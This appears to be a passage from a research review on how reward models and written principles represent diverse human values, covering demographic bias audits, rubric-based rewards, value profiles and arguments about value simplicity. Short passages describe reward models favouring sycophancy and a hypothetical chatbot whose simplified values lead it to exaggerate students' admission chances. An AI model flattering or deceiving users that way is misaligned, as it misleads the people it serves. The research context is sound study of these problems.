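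| Preference for female over male pronouns (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | Chose the female version in 51% of pairs |
| Preference for gender stereotypes (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | Chose the stereotype in 67% of pairs, the most of five models |

Only the agreement gap directly measures whether a reward model has learned a group's preferences, because it is based on the judgments of people in that group. A stereotype test concerns the people described in the replies, so a reward model could agree with women and men equally often and still prefer sentences that stereotype women. Average scores do not involve anyone's choices. A chatbot never has to choose between an answer for a physicist and an answer for an economist, so a difference between the two fields' averages need not affect which reply either person gets.

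### Values that come with the base model

A reward model can keep some of the value biases of the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Psychologists call these two kinds of value agency and communion.

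Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Across 54 versions of the question, the differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

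These ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The difference between the two was largest at the beginning and narrowed as training continued. With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two models from another team differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

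As with the choice of code in MDL, a small group may never supply enough comparisons to overcome this starting preference. That is an inference, because the experiments did not measure how well the models fitted different groups. They did show that two reward models can learn from the same people and still rank values differently, though they examined mostly one-word answers.

### From small preferences to changed faces

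Image generators use reward models too. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how images change when they are optimized for a reward model's score. They started with images of people from different groups, such as an Asian woman who is a doctor, and used a prompt that gave only the job, "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the random noise from which the generator makes the image, step by step, to raise the score.

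Images of people who did not look white often turned into images of people who did. This happened 76.1% of the time with the reward model ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. White people in the images almost always stayed white. With another model, PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

When the researchers scored matched images directly, HPS and ImageReward gave images of white people the highest scores on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". The differences varied in size, but a consistent difference is enough to push an optimiser towards images of white people. Scores for men and women in different jobs also tracked US employment statistics, although some reward models scored men higher even for jobs in which most workers are women.

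A classifier built on CLIP labeled the race of the people in the images, and HPS also started from CLIP, so shared errors could affect the exact percentages. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they list the training images, prompts, human rankings and network design as possible sources.

### Which cause explains the gaps?

Li and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to who supplied the preference data. Three pairs among their nine models help to test this. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B started from the same language model but learned from different comparisons, and their gaps by location were 8.1 and 5.1 points. The same is true of FsfairX-LLaMA3 and ArmoRM, whose gaps were 7.3 and 5.6 points. Two GRM models learned from the same comparisons but started from different language models, Llama and Gemma. Their gaps were 6.2 and 5.8 points by location, and 6.0 and 6.6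 by ethnicity. On these two attributes, changing the data made more difference than changing the starting model. But three pairs are few, and datasets differ in topics and label quality as well as in who made the judgements.

A more direct test is to change whose judgements a model learns from. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Language models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently, so the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, at least when one group supplies all the data.

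Larger samples are becoming available. Zhang and colleagues recruited 3,603 people in five countries for their Community Alignment dataset and told them to follow their own opinions instead of a set of rules. The median participant made 67 comparisons. At that rate, a group with 1% of the participants would supply about 2,400 comparisons, roughly twice as many as were needed to justify an exception of 1,000 bits in the earlier example. The three Sikhs in PRISM supplied only 52 sets of replies.

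Even with representative data, reward models could fit some groups worse than others because their labels are noisier. If one group's members pick the reply they prefer 80% of the time and another's only 70%, even the best model will predict the first group's choices more accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that the same person may also judge differently as their state changes during annotation, which a record of age or religion would not capture. Researchers could estimate this noise by showing people the same pair of replies twice. If the two choices are independent, someone who picks their preferred reply 80% of the time will give the same answer twice in 68% of cases, compared with 58% for someone at 70%.

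Hidden context is part of the explanation whenever groups want different replies to the same message. The reward models in Li and colleagues' audit scored conversations without the participants' survey answers, so they could not adapt to a person's religion unless the conversation revealed it. Elle's steering experiment supplied some of the missing information, but only after training. A model trained without demographic labels alongside preferences has had no chance to learn what those labels imply. Adding the survey answers during training would be a better test.

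The evidence on simplicity is the weakest. Li and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to be fairer, but warned that the models also differed in their training data. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest gaps by age and ethnicity. It had the largest gap by religion, but that figure is unreliable because it includes tiny groups. Elle compared seven models, including two Pythia models of different sizes, but this was not a controlled test of size. Christian and colleagues found that the underlying Llama and Gemma language models generally differed more in how they ranked "freedom" and "love" as size increased. If a lack of capacity caused this difference, one would expect it to shrink with size.

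A result in *PAFO* (2026) also suggests that model capacity is not always the limit. The paper argues that a reward model trained on everyone's data mostly learns the majority's preferences. After further training on a minority's data, the same model captures that minority's preferences better without being made larger, so it already had the capacity to represent them. This does not show whether it could represent both groups' preferences at once.

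| Possible cause | Closest comparison | What prevents a firm conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who was sampled | Fine-tuning on different groups' ratings | Real datasets mix groups instead of using only one |
| Base model | Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings (Christian and colleagues) | No measurement of group agreement |
| Noisier labels | Keeping one rating per group (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*) | Evens out the number of ratings, not their consistency |
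| Hidden context | Adding demographic information to prompts (Elle) | The models had not learned to use it |
| Simplicity | Reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (Li and colleagues) | Training data and base models also changed |

None of these audits varies simplicity while holding the other causes fixed. Making the groups equal in size would not be enough to isolate the effect of simplicity, since Bell and Sagun's image classifiers widened some gaps between equally sized groups.

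Christian and colleagues' training method would suit such an experiment. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix with a limited number of dimensions, in their case always 32. Researchers could train several reward models with limits of, say, 4, 32 and 256, using the same base model and comparisons, and state each person's group in the input. Models with higher limits might then match a small group's choices more often, but the majority's no more often. If that increase also appeared on new choices from the small group and in repeated training runs, the tighter limit would be the most likely reason the simpler models had missed the group's preferences.

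## Values summarised as written principles or a few representatives

An agreement gap can show that a reward model fits a group badly, but not which of the group's values the model has missed, and people can't identify those values by reading billions of weights. Some researchers therefore compress preferences into a form people can read and correct, such as a list of principles, a paragraph about each person, or a small panel of representatives. These summaries are far smaller than the sets of judgements they are based on, so they can lose rare values too, but a reader has some chance of noticing what is missing.

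### From a constitution to a reward

A constitution is a written set of principles for how a model should behave. In constitutional AI, the original form of this approach, a language model uses the principles to pick the better of two replies, and developers train on its choices. Developers can't easily tell how much each principle counts, because that depends on how the language model interprets the principles and resolves conflicts between them.

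Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, gave each criterion an explicit weight. They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models and worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the document into a rubric of 329 items, each with a definition of one behaviour, a scale and notes for the grader.
2. A language model scored several candidate replies to each prompt on 89 of these items.
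3. The same model read the whole constitution and ranked the candidates from best to worst.
4. The researchers fitted a weight for each item so that the weighted sum of a reply's scores predicted the rankings.
5. They used this sum as the reward, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each of a new set of prompts, and fine-tuned the model on those replies.

The wording of the items determines which distinctions the reward can capture. An early draft had one item for political balance. The researchers split it into separate items for liberal and conservative arguments, because a single scale could not distinguish a reply with arguments for both sides from one with arguments for neither.

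With s₁ as a reply's score on the first item and w₁ as that item's weight, the reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The weights come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. A reply with reward r comes first with probability e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the candidates. The winner then drops out, and the same rule applies to the rest. Three replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 finish in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

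Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models' replies more conservative, even on subjects excluded from training, such as abortion and guns. Raising the weights on helpfulness produced more helpful replies but also more harmful ones.

One model, Gemma, had also ranked replies in a way that gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. After the researchers penalised sycophancy instead, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Fein and colleagues had tried removing a fixed direction from a reward model, but this did not solve the problem because agreement is sometimes right. With the rubric, the grader accounts for context by deleting the user's opinion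 from the prompt, getting a fresh reply from the model, and checking whether the model's judgement has changed.

### A closed list keeps out biases and values alike

A reward that can depend only on the criteria listed in a rubric is less able to learn anything else. To test this, Gaebler and colleagues asked models which of two jobs would suit a person, where women held at least 90% of one occupation and at most 10% of the other. When a preference label in the training data went against the gender stereotype, they reversed it with probability q, which they raised from 0 to 1. Models trained with conventional reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as q rose, for both jobs and films. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but no item records which group benefits, so the reward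 had little way to learn the stereotype.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The conventional reward models learned from 400 pairs of hiring recommendations, while the rubric's weights came from 200 of those pairs plus uncorrupted rankings on three other subjects, which may have made the weights more stable.

The rubric would have resisted the reversed labels just as well if they had come from people with a sincere value that no item describes. The 89 scores act like a short embedding, so two replies with the same scores rank equally. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that developers have no direct control over a behaviour the rubric omits, and that training may push the model towards it as a side effect. A missing item is at least easier to spot and add than a missing direction in a network.

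A value that has been written down can still be removed when the list is shortened. The researchers cut the rubric from 329 items to 89 to reduce grading. Apart from the items they needed for steering, they kept an item only if its scores varied enough in at least one of their four tests. The threshold was 0.47 bits of entropy, which is the entropy of a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time. An item that applies 5% of the time has 0.29 bits and falls below the threshold. This filter was reasonable for an experiment on four subjects, since many items concerned situations that never came up. But a developer who applied it to everyday conversations would remove criteria for rare situations, however much those criteria matter when the situations arise.

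A short principle can still cover cases that nobody listed. For example, one item rewards care grounded in the user's situation. A grader that has information about Pell Grants could use that item to favour the grant reply for a student who mentions a low income. The principle can be short because the language model that reads it supplies the background knowledge, but this helps less with groups the model has little information about.

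### From preferences back to principles

A developer can extract principles from people's choices instead of starting with principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding the list of at most n principles that best helps a language model reproduce a set of comparisons between replies. A language model first proposes principles that would explain each comparison. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each remaining principle picks the reply that people chose. It discards principles that predict more choices incorrectly than correctly or that are relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and uses the top n as the constitution.

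This ranking favours broad, weak principles over narrow, strong ones. In one dataset of public chatbot comparisons, a principle that prefers overly long replies was relevant in 97.1% of comparisons and right in 57.1% of those. The table compares it with a hypothetical value that is relevant in 8% of comparisons and right in 90% of those. The last column shows how many bits each would save compared with guessing.

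| Principle | Relevant cases per 1,000 | Correct minus incorrect | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer overly lengthy replies | 971 | 138 | 14 |
| Hypothetical narrow value | 80 | 64 | 42 |

The narrow value saves three times as many bits, so MDL favours storing it more strongly. Inverse Constitutional AI would discard it for falling below 10%, and would rank it lower even if it were kept. The selection rule causes this loss, and a developer could avoid it by lowering the threshold and counting bits. Findeis and colleagues chose the 10% rule to avoid overly specific principles that don't generalise. They also warn that social and cultural biases often affect small parts of a dataset, so their absence from a constitution does not show that the data are free of them.

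Findeis and colleagues say that a small limit n on the number of principles regularises strongly, while a larger n allows finer principles that apply to fewer examples. They chose n = 5 after a test in which more principles brought little improvement, but they had generated the test data from only three rules.

Separate constitutions can keep preferences that a shared one would drop. One study took two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region, whose opinions of particular language models differed from the average. With the first group's own constitution, GPT-4o reproduced 77% of that group's choices, compared with 58% without a constitution and 50% with the other group's. For the second group, the figures were 61%, 57% and 38%. The first group's principles favoured concise replies, although PRISM participants as a whole tended to prefer longer ones. These figures overstate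 how well the method works, because each constitution was tested on the same comparisons that had produced it, 30 for the first group and 80 for the second.

A written summary can also make a good judge slightly worse. On new comparisons of a common kind, GPT-4o matched people's choices 72.6% of the time without a constitution and 68.5% with one. The gap is small for tests of 65 pairs each, but Findeis and colleagues plausibly suggest that GPT-4o followed the short list of principles instead of using a more nuanced understanding.

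### A paragraph about each person

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much a written summary loses. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second, the decoder, reads the description and predicts the person's other ratings. The usable information in a description is

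test loss with no information about the person − test loss with the description

Suppose the decoder's loss is 1.00 bits per rating with no information about the person, 0.80 given the person's earlier ratings, and 0.85 given only the profile. The earlier ratings then contain 0.20 bits of usable information and the profile contains 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

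Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% in the study's four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The quality of the encoder mattered, since profiles from two smaller Gemma models did not significantly improve predictions of toxicity ratings.

In four of the five datasets that recorded demographic details, profiles held more usable information than those details did. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party loyalties predict a great deal. For toxicity, people differed mainly in how much offensive language they tolerated, and those differences appeared within every demographic group in the data. A reward model could therefore fit the less tolerant people badly, and an audit comparing groups by age or ethnicity could still find no gap in agreement.

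The 70% figure is an average, so, like LoRe's accuracy, it could be this high even if the profiles of a small group keep almost nothing. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out who cannot be represented well. They expect profiles to do worse for people whose values ordinary language does not commonly express, and they tested only profiles in English.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried to describe everybody with a handful of profiles, assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity and 51% about political opinions, and eight did roughly as well as a profile for each person. Shared profiles kept much less of the information about hate speech and moral judgements. The "raters" in the moral dataset were about 4,500 written values, rights and duties instead of people, so, unsurprisingly, eight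 profiles could not cover them. They cannot rule out that their method missed better groupings.

Their method puts rare values at a disadvantage. It chooses the set of profiles with the lowest total loss, so a small group gets a profile only if that reduces the loss more than another profile would. The candidates were also only 100 profiles drawn at random. If 1% of people hold a value, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that no candidate comes from someone who holds it.

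### Values cards

Written principles can also merge different values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that principles in constitutions for AI models are often vague, citing an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Even "honesty" covers several values. One person trying to be honest looks for doubts about the evidence, another looks for ways their words could mislead, and a third checks whether what they say feels true to them. An assistant that followed the first person's approach would qualify its claims, while one that followed the second's would phrase them more carefully.

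Their alternative is a values card, which lists what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. It includes only things the person cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the intimacy would go on the card.

A chatbot collected the cards by interviewing 500 Americans about three difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values. Participants then read short stories in which somebody moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser in that context. Where a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. The 100 links form what they call a moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web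 pages, then ranks values higher when many links lead to them, especially links from other highly ranked values.

The cards keep distinctions that a one-word principle would lose, and because each link is tied to a context, different values can take priority in different situations. But a majority decides which links exist, so the links don't record a minority's different idea of wisdom. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, about 4% of cases. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so the links may partly reflect its views.

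A value that comes from rare experience can still rank highly. "Informed Autonomy", which came from someone with relevant personal experience of the abortion question, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can find expertise without choosing experts in advance, though it is one example. They did not train a model on the graph, so it is unknown how much of the cards' detail would survive training.

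### A few rankings to stand for everyone

A developer could also keep a small set of preferences instead of written principles. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to replace the rankings of n people with k representative rankings. Each representative could then become a separate reward model in a mixture. Unlike the users of a low-rank model, people don't each get their own blend, so anything that no representative expresses is lost.

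If k representatives stand for n people, each stands for n/k of them. The paper defines three rules, each requiring that if at least t × n/k people agree on something, at least t representatives agree on it too. The rules differ in what people have to agree on.

- **Positional proportionality:** a given reply is among their top few (top one, top two and so on).
- **Pairwise proportionality:** one given reply is better than another.
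- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** a given set of replies fills their top places, in any order.

In the paper's example, two people rank three replies A-B-C, one ranks them B-C-A, and one ranks them C-A-B. With two representatives, any view that two people share needs at least one representative.

| Representatives | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-B and C-B-A | Met | Fails: three people prefer B to C | Fails: A and B are two people's top two |
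| B-A-C and C-A-B | Fails: two people put A first | Met | Fails: two people put A first |
| A-B-C and B-A-C | Fails: two people have C in their top two | Fails: two people prefer C to A | Met |
| A-B-C and C-A-B | Met | Met | Met |

The first three pairs come from the paper and show that satisfying one rule does not guarantee satisfying the others. The fourth pair satisfies all three rules.

Halpern and colleagues prove that one efficient algorithm always satisfies the positional rule and another always satisfies the solid-coalition rule. The proof for solid coalitions treats a ranking as a path that starts with no replies and adds them one at a time, from best to worst. Each person's path gets a weight of k/n, so the total weight passing through a set of replies is k/n times the number of people who rank that set above all other replies. A standard theorem about network flows then allows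 k whole paths to replace the fractional ones, so that the number passing through any set is at least its old weight rounded down.

The pairwise rule has no such guarantee. For any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, some collection of rankings makes the rule impossible to satisfy. These failures come from loops like the Condorcet cycle, since no single ranking can follow every step of a loop. They may be rare, as the paper's example with four people and two representatives needs 24 replies, and an exhaustive search found no failures with up to seven. The developer can satisfy all three rules at once if preferences are single-peaked. This means the replies lie along a line, say from cautious to permissive, and each person likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

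Weakening the pairwise rule so that a view needs twice as many supporters to earn each representative makes the rule possible to satisfy, but it then guarantees very little. The developer can satisfy it without looking at anyone's preferences by picking any ranking, giving it to half of the representatives (rounding up if k is odd), and giving the others the reverse.

### Where the guarantee begins

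With a million people and 20 representatives, n/k is 50,000. If 50,000 people put the grant reply first, the positional rule requires at least one representative to do so. It requires none for 49,999 people and only one for 99,999. A smaller group may still be represented, as the single person who ranked the replies C-A-B is in the last row of the table, but nothing guarantees this.

This loss comes from simplicity, because adding representatives lowers the threshold even when what people want stays the same. The developer needs 100 representatives to guarantee a place for a group of 1%. With 20 representatives, the threshold stays at 5% however many people take part, whereas under MDL the smallest group worth an exception shrinks as the data grow.

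People also have to agree in exactly the way the rule requires. Suppose 60,000 people like three replies that mention the grant. If those three fill everyone's top three places, the solid-coalition rule gives them a representative with the same top three. If 20,000 of them rank one other reply above at least one of the three, only 40,000 people still count as a coalition for that set. The guarantee then no longer applies, although all 60,000 care about the grant as much as before. The positional rule would still put each of the three replies in some representative's top four, but each might be in a different representative's.

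These results assume that everyone ranks every reply, but annotators usually compare only a few. Halpern and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for partial rankings, and whether a reward model could learn the representatives' rankings. A developer would also have to decide how to use the panel. If the 20 representatives vote on which reply to send, a group with one representative loses 19 to 1.

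## Simplicity as a guide to what people or machines value

A developer can cut a list of principles from 329 items to 89 because a short list is easier to use, without believing that human values are simple. Two stronger ideas treat simplicity as a guide to the values themselves. The first is that the simplest account of what a person wants is probably the right one. The second is that a mind's own values tend to become simpler as it learns. Both rest mostly on argument, although recent experiments are relevant to the second.

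### No short description of a goal

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Complexity of value*, argues that no short description of a goal captures what people want. "Short" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. His example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and adventure. In his view, the list can't be reduced to happiness. More freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have more effective methods, such as keeping a vast number of brains in constant pleasure.

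According to the thesis, human values contain many facts that no simple rule generates, attempts to compress them into an elegant principle fail, and leaving out a small part can ruin the result. An AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of human values might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. For example, it might create everything that makes a life go well except a conscious being to live it. If so, the length of a value's description is a poor guide to how much harm dropping it would do.

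Yudkowsky supports the claim about compression by counting strings. There are so many fewer short strings than long ones that fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a 990-byte description. But human values are not a random string. By the same reasoning, we would expect no short law to fit a table of planetary positions, yet Newton found one that does. Past failures to reduce all values to one, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt with pleasure, are more relevant evidence. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can settle the matter without first settling what makes a goal right.

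A complex value isn't necessarily hard to learn from data. Language models store billions of numbers and learn a lot about what people like from ordinary text. The bounds on learning from demonstrations showed that having many features does not by itself require an impossible amount of data. A short rule can also be hard to learn. Paren's transformers, for example, had difficulty determining whether a set of bits contained an odd number of ones.

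Yudkowsky treats the difficulty of learning a value as a further problem, which arises when the examples don't reveal every part of it. If every happy person in the data is conscious, a learner can't tell from the data that consciousness matters. Grace observes in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that the usual illustrations involve someone writing a description and forgetting something like boredom or consciousness. A learner may make different mistakes from a forgetful author, so these illustrations are weak evidence of how well it would do.

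The thesis also applies only to goals that are complete as written. "Find out what people want and do that" is short, but the AI still has to work out people's values from what they say and do.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough for this task. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, the pair fits when

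p(R) = π

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because the planner can ignore the reward and output π. Suppose a student wants a Pell Grant but puts off the form every evening until the deadline passes. The table shows five pairs of planner and reward function that fit her behaviour equally well.

| Pair | What she values | How she chooses | What an assistant pursuing that reward would do |
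|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | The grant and some free time | Gives too much weight to tonight's effort | Help her submit the form on time |
| Fully rational | Doing exactly what she does | Picks the action with the highest reward | Help her miss the deadline |
| Fully anti-rational | Doing anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Push her to change everything she does |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of responses | Have no reason to do anything |
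| Reasonable, with both parts reversed | The opposite of what she really values | Reverses each value, then procrastinates as before | Keep her from getting the grant |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. They are short because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Any fitting pair already generates π, since a program can run p on R. The shortest program for π is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest fitting pair. The rational pair needs only two more instructions: give one point to whatever π does and none to anything else, then choose the action with the most points. The anti-rational pair reverses both instructions, and the indifferent pair sets every reward to zero and outputs π. If K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant,

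K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest fitting pair) + c

The reversed pair is also about as short as the reasonable one, because it only adds two minus signs. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. In a language where the single character 0 stood for the reasonable pair, the degenerate pairs would be much longer than it.

More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of π. Under minimum description length (MDL), better predictions can justify a longer description, but all five pairs predict the same behaviour.

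### Could the reasonable pair be the shortest?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, though the theorem does not prove this. One reason they give is that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a reasonable pair has to specify by how much. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so selecting one reasonable pair requires information about who is judging.

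One reply is that if people really have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the reasonable pair, which describes those goals and imperfections, may be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Each degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable pair, because it has to specify π and the shortest way to write π would be p(R). A search through programs in order of length would find the reasonable pair first. Human biases are intricate, but this does not refute the reply, since every program for the behaviour has to reproduce their effects.

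The conjecture may also prove too much, because similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. A physicist could easily turn any correct theory into a description of the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event.

But a reasonable pair has to encode more than behaviour, because it also determines how far each action falls short of the best one available. In the rational and indifferent pairs this shortfall is always zero, and in the anti-rational pair it is the same at every step. The reasonable pair therefore has to be longer than the other three, unless some short procedure can recover people's mistakes from their behaviour. Nobody has found such a procedure, but that is only weak evidence that none exists.

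The reversed pair is a more serious problem for the reply. An engineer can write the same program to maximise a score or to minimise the negative of that score, and neither version need be longer. An assistant that took the negative score as the person's goal would work against them. Simplicity could therefore favour the right division between goals and mistakes without determining the sign of the goals. The shortest program for a brain might also have no separate parts for goals and planning.

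Developers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about values and rationality that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. One such assumption, built into the Bradley-Terry model, is that people choose the option they value more at least half of the time. This rules out the reversed pair, but it also means that consistent biases are counted as values. If annotators pick longer replies out of habit, the model will represent length as something they value. The opposite mistake, treating a value as an error, is a particular risk for minorities. Ideas of what is irrational differ between cultures, so developers could make this mistake about another group's value by relying on an assumption that seems obvious to them.

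### How values might become simpler

Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, suggests that an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. An agent revising its values balances simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it already has, much as a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data.

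A broader value can absorb an exception. Suppose a college chatbot has separate values for telling low-income students about grants, disabled students about campus access and foreign students about visas. It might come to represent all three as "tell students what matters in their situation". The chatbot would no longer store a separate exception for low-income students, but it would still tell them about grants. It might also start telling students with babies about childcare, which none of the earlier values covered.

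A broader value can also discard an exception. Suppose the chatbot values honesty about each student's chances of admission, and its values merge into "get students into the best possible college". Honesty now matters only when it serves that aim, so the chatbot exaggerates a student's chances if this encourages more applications. Ngo's own example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian (someone who aims only to maximise welfare), and starts lying whenever it is useful. An exception survives, however rare it is, if the broader value leads to the same action in those cases.

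Ngo also describes a value that doesn't fit under any broader one. If an agent has ten values of 100 bits each and nine of them merge into one of 150 bits, the tenth's share of the total description rises from 10% to 40%. He suggests that the agent could then simplify its values considerably by dropping the tenth. But dropping it saves 100 bits both before and after the merger, so a learner that weighs bits saved against lost fit has no new reason to drop it.

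He thinks several features of AI training could push in this direction, including the simplicity bias of neural networks and penalties on large weights. He also expects AI systems to simplify their values less than people do, because brains face tighter limits on size and data. He agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

### Why would simplicity win?

A commenter on Ngo's post asks why an agent that cares about three things would replace them with a fourth that summarises them. The summary might be a useful shortcut, but the agent could keep checking it against the original three. Someone who loves two friends might work to improve the whole economy for their sake without coming to love everybody equally. To make the replacement, the agent would have to value simplicity for its own sake, and strongly enough to override its other values.

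Ngo replies that specific values often give no clear answer. Two rules can conflict, and a rule against lying does not settle what counts as a lie. A capable mind would notice these gaps and look for a principle that fills them. This gives an agent a reason to revise its values, but not necessarily to simplify them. Another commenter points out that an agent could add an exception, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins". As chess players gain expertise, their rules become more detailed and full of exceptions.

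People also differ in how much they simplify. Ngo notes that people rarely try to systematise their taste in food. A commenter cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. In one case, 73% of students at the University of Pennsylvania found the act permissible, while none of the other eleven groups had a majority who did. Working-class people nearby were often puzzled to be asked why it was wrong. Reducing morality to avoiding harm may therefore be a habit of some educated Westerners, and an AI that did the same would drop values that many other people hold.

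Another comment describes how a value that is always outvoted could be erased. An agent can delete such a value without changing anything it does, and so save effort. The deletion would matter later, in a situation where the value would have won.

### Do models' values become more uniform?

If Ngo's argument is right, broader values should replace specific ones during training. The available experiments test whether models' values become more alike, more consistent or less sensitive to context, but they do not track this replacement directly.

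Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility, or numerical value, to each outcome. The preferences of more capable models fitted these utilities better, and their utilities were more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text.

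Part of the convergence could come from less noisy answers. Suppose two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.9. If half of the variation in each model's measured utilities is noise, the measured correlation is only 0.45. If the noise falls to 5%, the measured correlation rises to about 0.86, even though neither model's values have changed. Consistent preferences are also not necessarily simple, since a model that assigned 500 unrelated numbers to the 500 outcomes would be perfectly consistent.

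Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. They placed both on ten broad values, such as tradition, security and power. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, and most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Closed-source models clustered most tightly, and open-source models were slightly more scattered.

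Of 21 representative models, 11 gave less varied answers than the population of any country. One person who answered the same survey repeatedly would also vary less than a nation, which makes this comparison less striking. Newer models' answers were not always less varied. Claude Opus 4.6 had a dispersion of 0.480, while the much older GPT-3.5 had 0.099. Results for ten broad values also cannot show what happens to rare or fine-grained ones.

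*The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar convergence in 105 models' one-word answers across 96 categories. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when models learn to imitate example replies. This suggests that training after pretraining can make models more alike, but the answers were not about values.

Scale may have the opposite effect within a single model. *Value Portrait* (2025) covered 44 models and found that larger models distinguished more sharply between values, while smaller ones in the same family scored them all similarly. Models can therefore become more alike while each draws finer distinctions between values.

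Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that models become more consistent as they get larger. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each slightly more desirable than the last, and had models compare every step with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should never choose a better step less often than a worse one. On average, the models met this standard in 59.5% of cases. Without written reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle model still did best.

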